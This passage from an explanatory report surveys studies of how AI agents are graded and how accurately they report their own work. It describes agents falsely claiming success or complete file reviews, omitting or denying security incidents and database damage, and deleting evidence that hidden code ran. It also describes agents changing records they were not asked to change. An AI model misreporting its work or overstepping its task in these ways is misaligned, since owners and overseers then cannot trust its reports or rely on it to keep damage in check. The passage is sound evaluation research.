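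A matching database doesn't prove that the agent did any work, though. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In some of these, the right response is to refuse the request and leave the database unchanged.

Later benchmarks also check for unwanted changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lists every record that an agent added, changed or deleted, and fails the agent for any change that the task did not call for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state with the expected state in 507 business tasks, and flags duplicate records and changes to unrelated records.

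The tests in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) checked only that the requested result existed, so the paper adds a separate review of the agents' requests. Unrequested changes were rare, but in one task that asked the agent only to read an access token, three of four models tried to replace it.

While these benchmarks grade the agent's work, other studies compare it with what the agent says about it. Advani did this with AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success". The share was higher for the easiest tasks (88.2%) than for the hardest (70.1%), so the check is worth doing on simple tasks too. The models were old by 2026 standards, and the sample left out agent designs that always write "success".

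Smyth and colleagues tested twelve newer models on file reviews that the models were able to finish, in 1,140 runs. A program checked the tool calls and found that in 67.9% of runs, the agent had not seen a single line of at least one file. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. When it falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when it had opened every file. There were only five review tasks, all designed to be demanding, so the rates may not apply to other work.

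An agent may also repeat a false message from the system it is using. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase and received a forged success message. It ended the task without checking the order's status.

The final state may also not show what happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects containing a file that programs load by mistake because it has the same name as a software library. Hidden code in the file ran in 62 trials, but the agent's final report mentioned the security problem in only 13 of them. One agent claimed that the file had never run, although an independent log recorded 19 executions. In two other trials, GPT-5.6-luna deleted or overwrote the marker file that the hidden code had left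 behind, so only the file-system log still showed that the code had run.

Reporting errors are also common in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions, and inaccurate reports made up 22.58% of the problems it found, according to Smyth and colleagues. It counted only problems that developers objected to, so it missed false reports that nobody noticed.

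The tests by Kaya and colleagues are closest to the shop's situation. Six small models worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials, many with a hidden hazard, such as a backup table that looked unused. A program measured the damage by checking how the database had changed, without relying on the agent's report. In at least 20% of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change.

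Both figures are minimums, because the scoring program also accepted some misleading reports. Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, added this analysis after seeing their first results. Larger models may run out of turns less often, but an owner can still find a damaged database with no report to check and must then work from the records alone.
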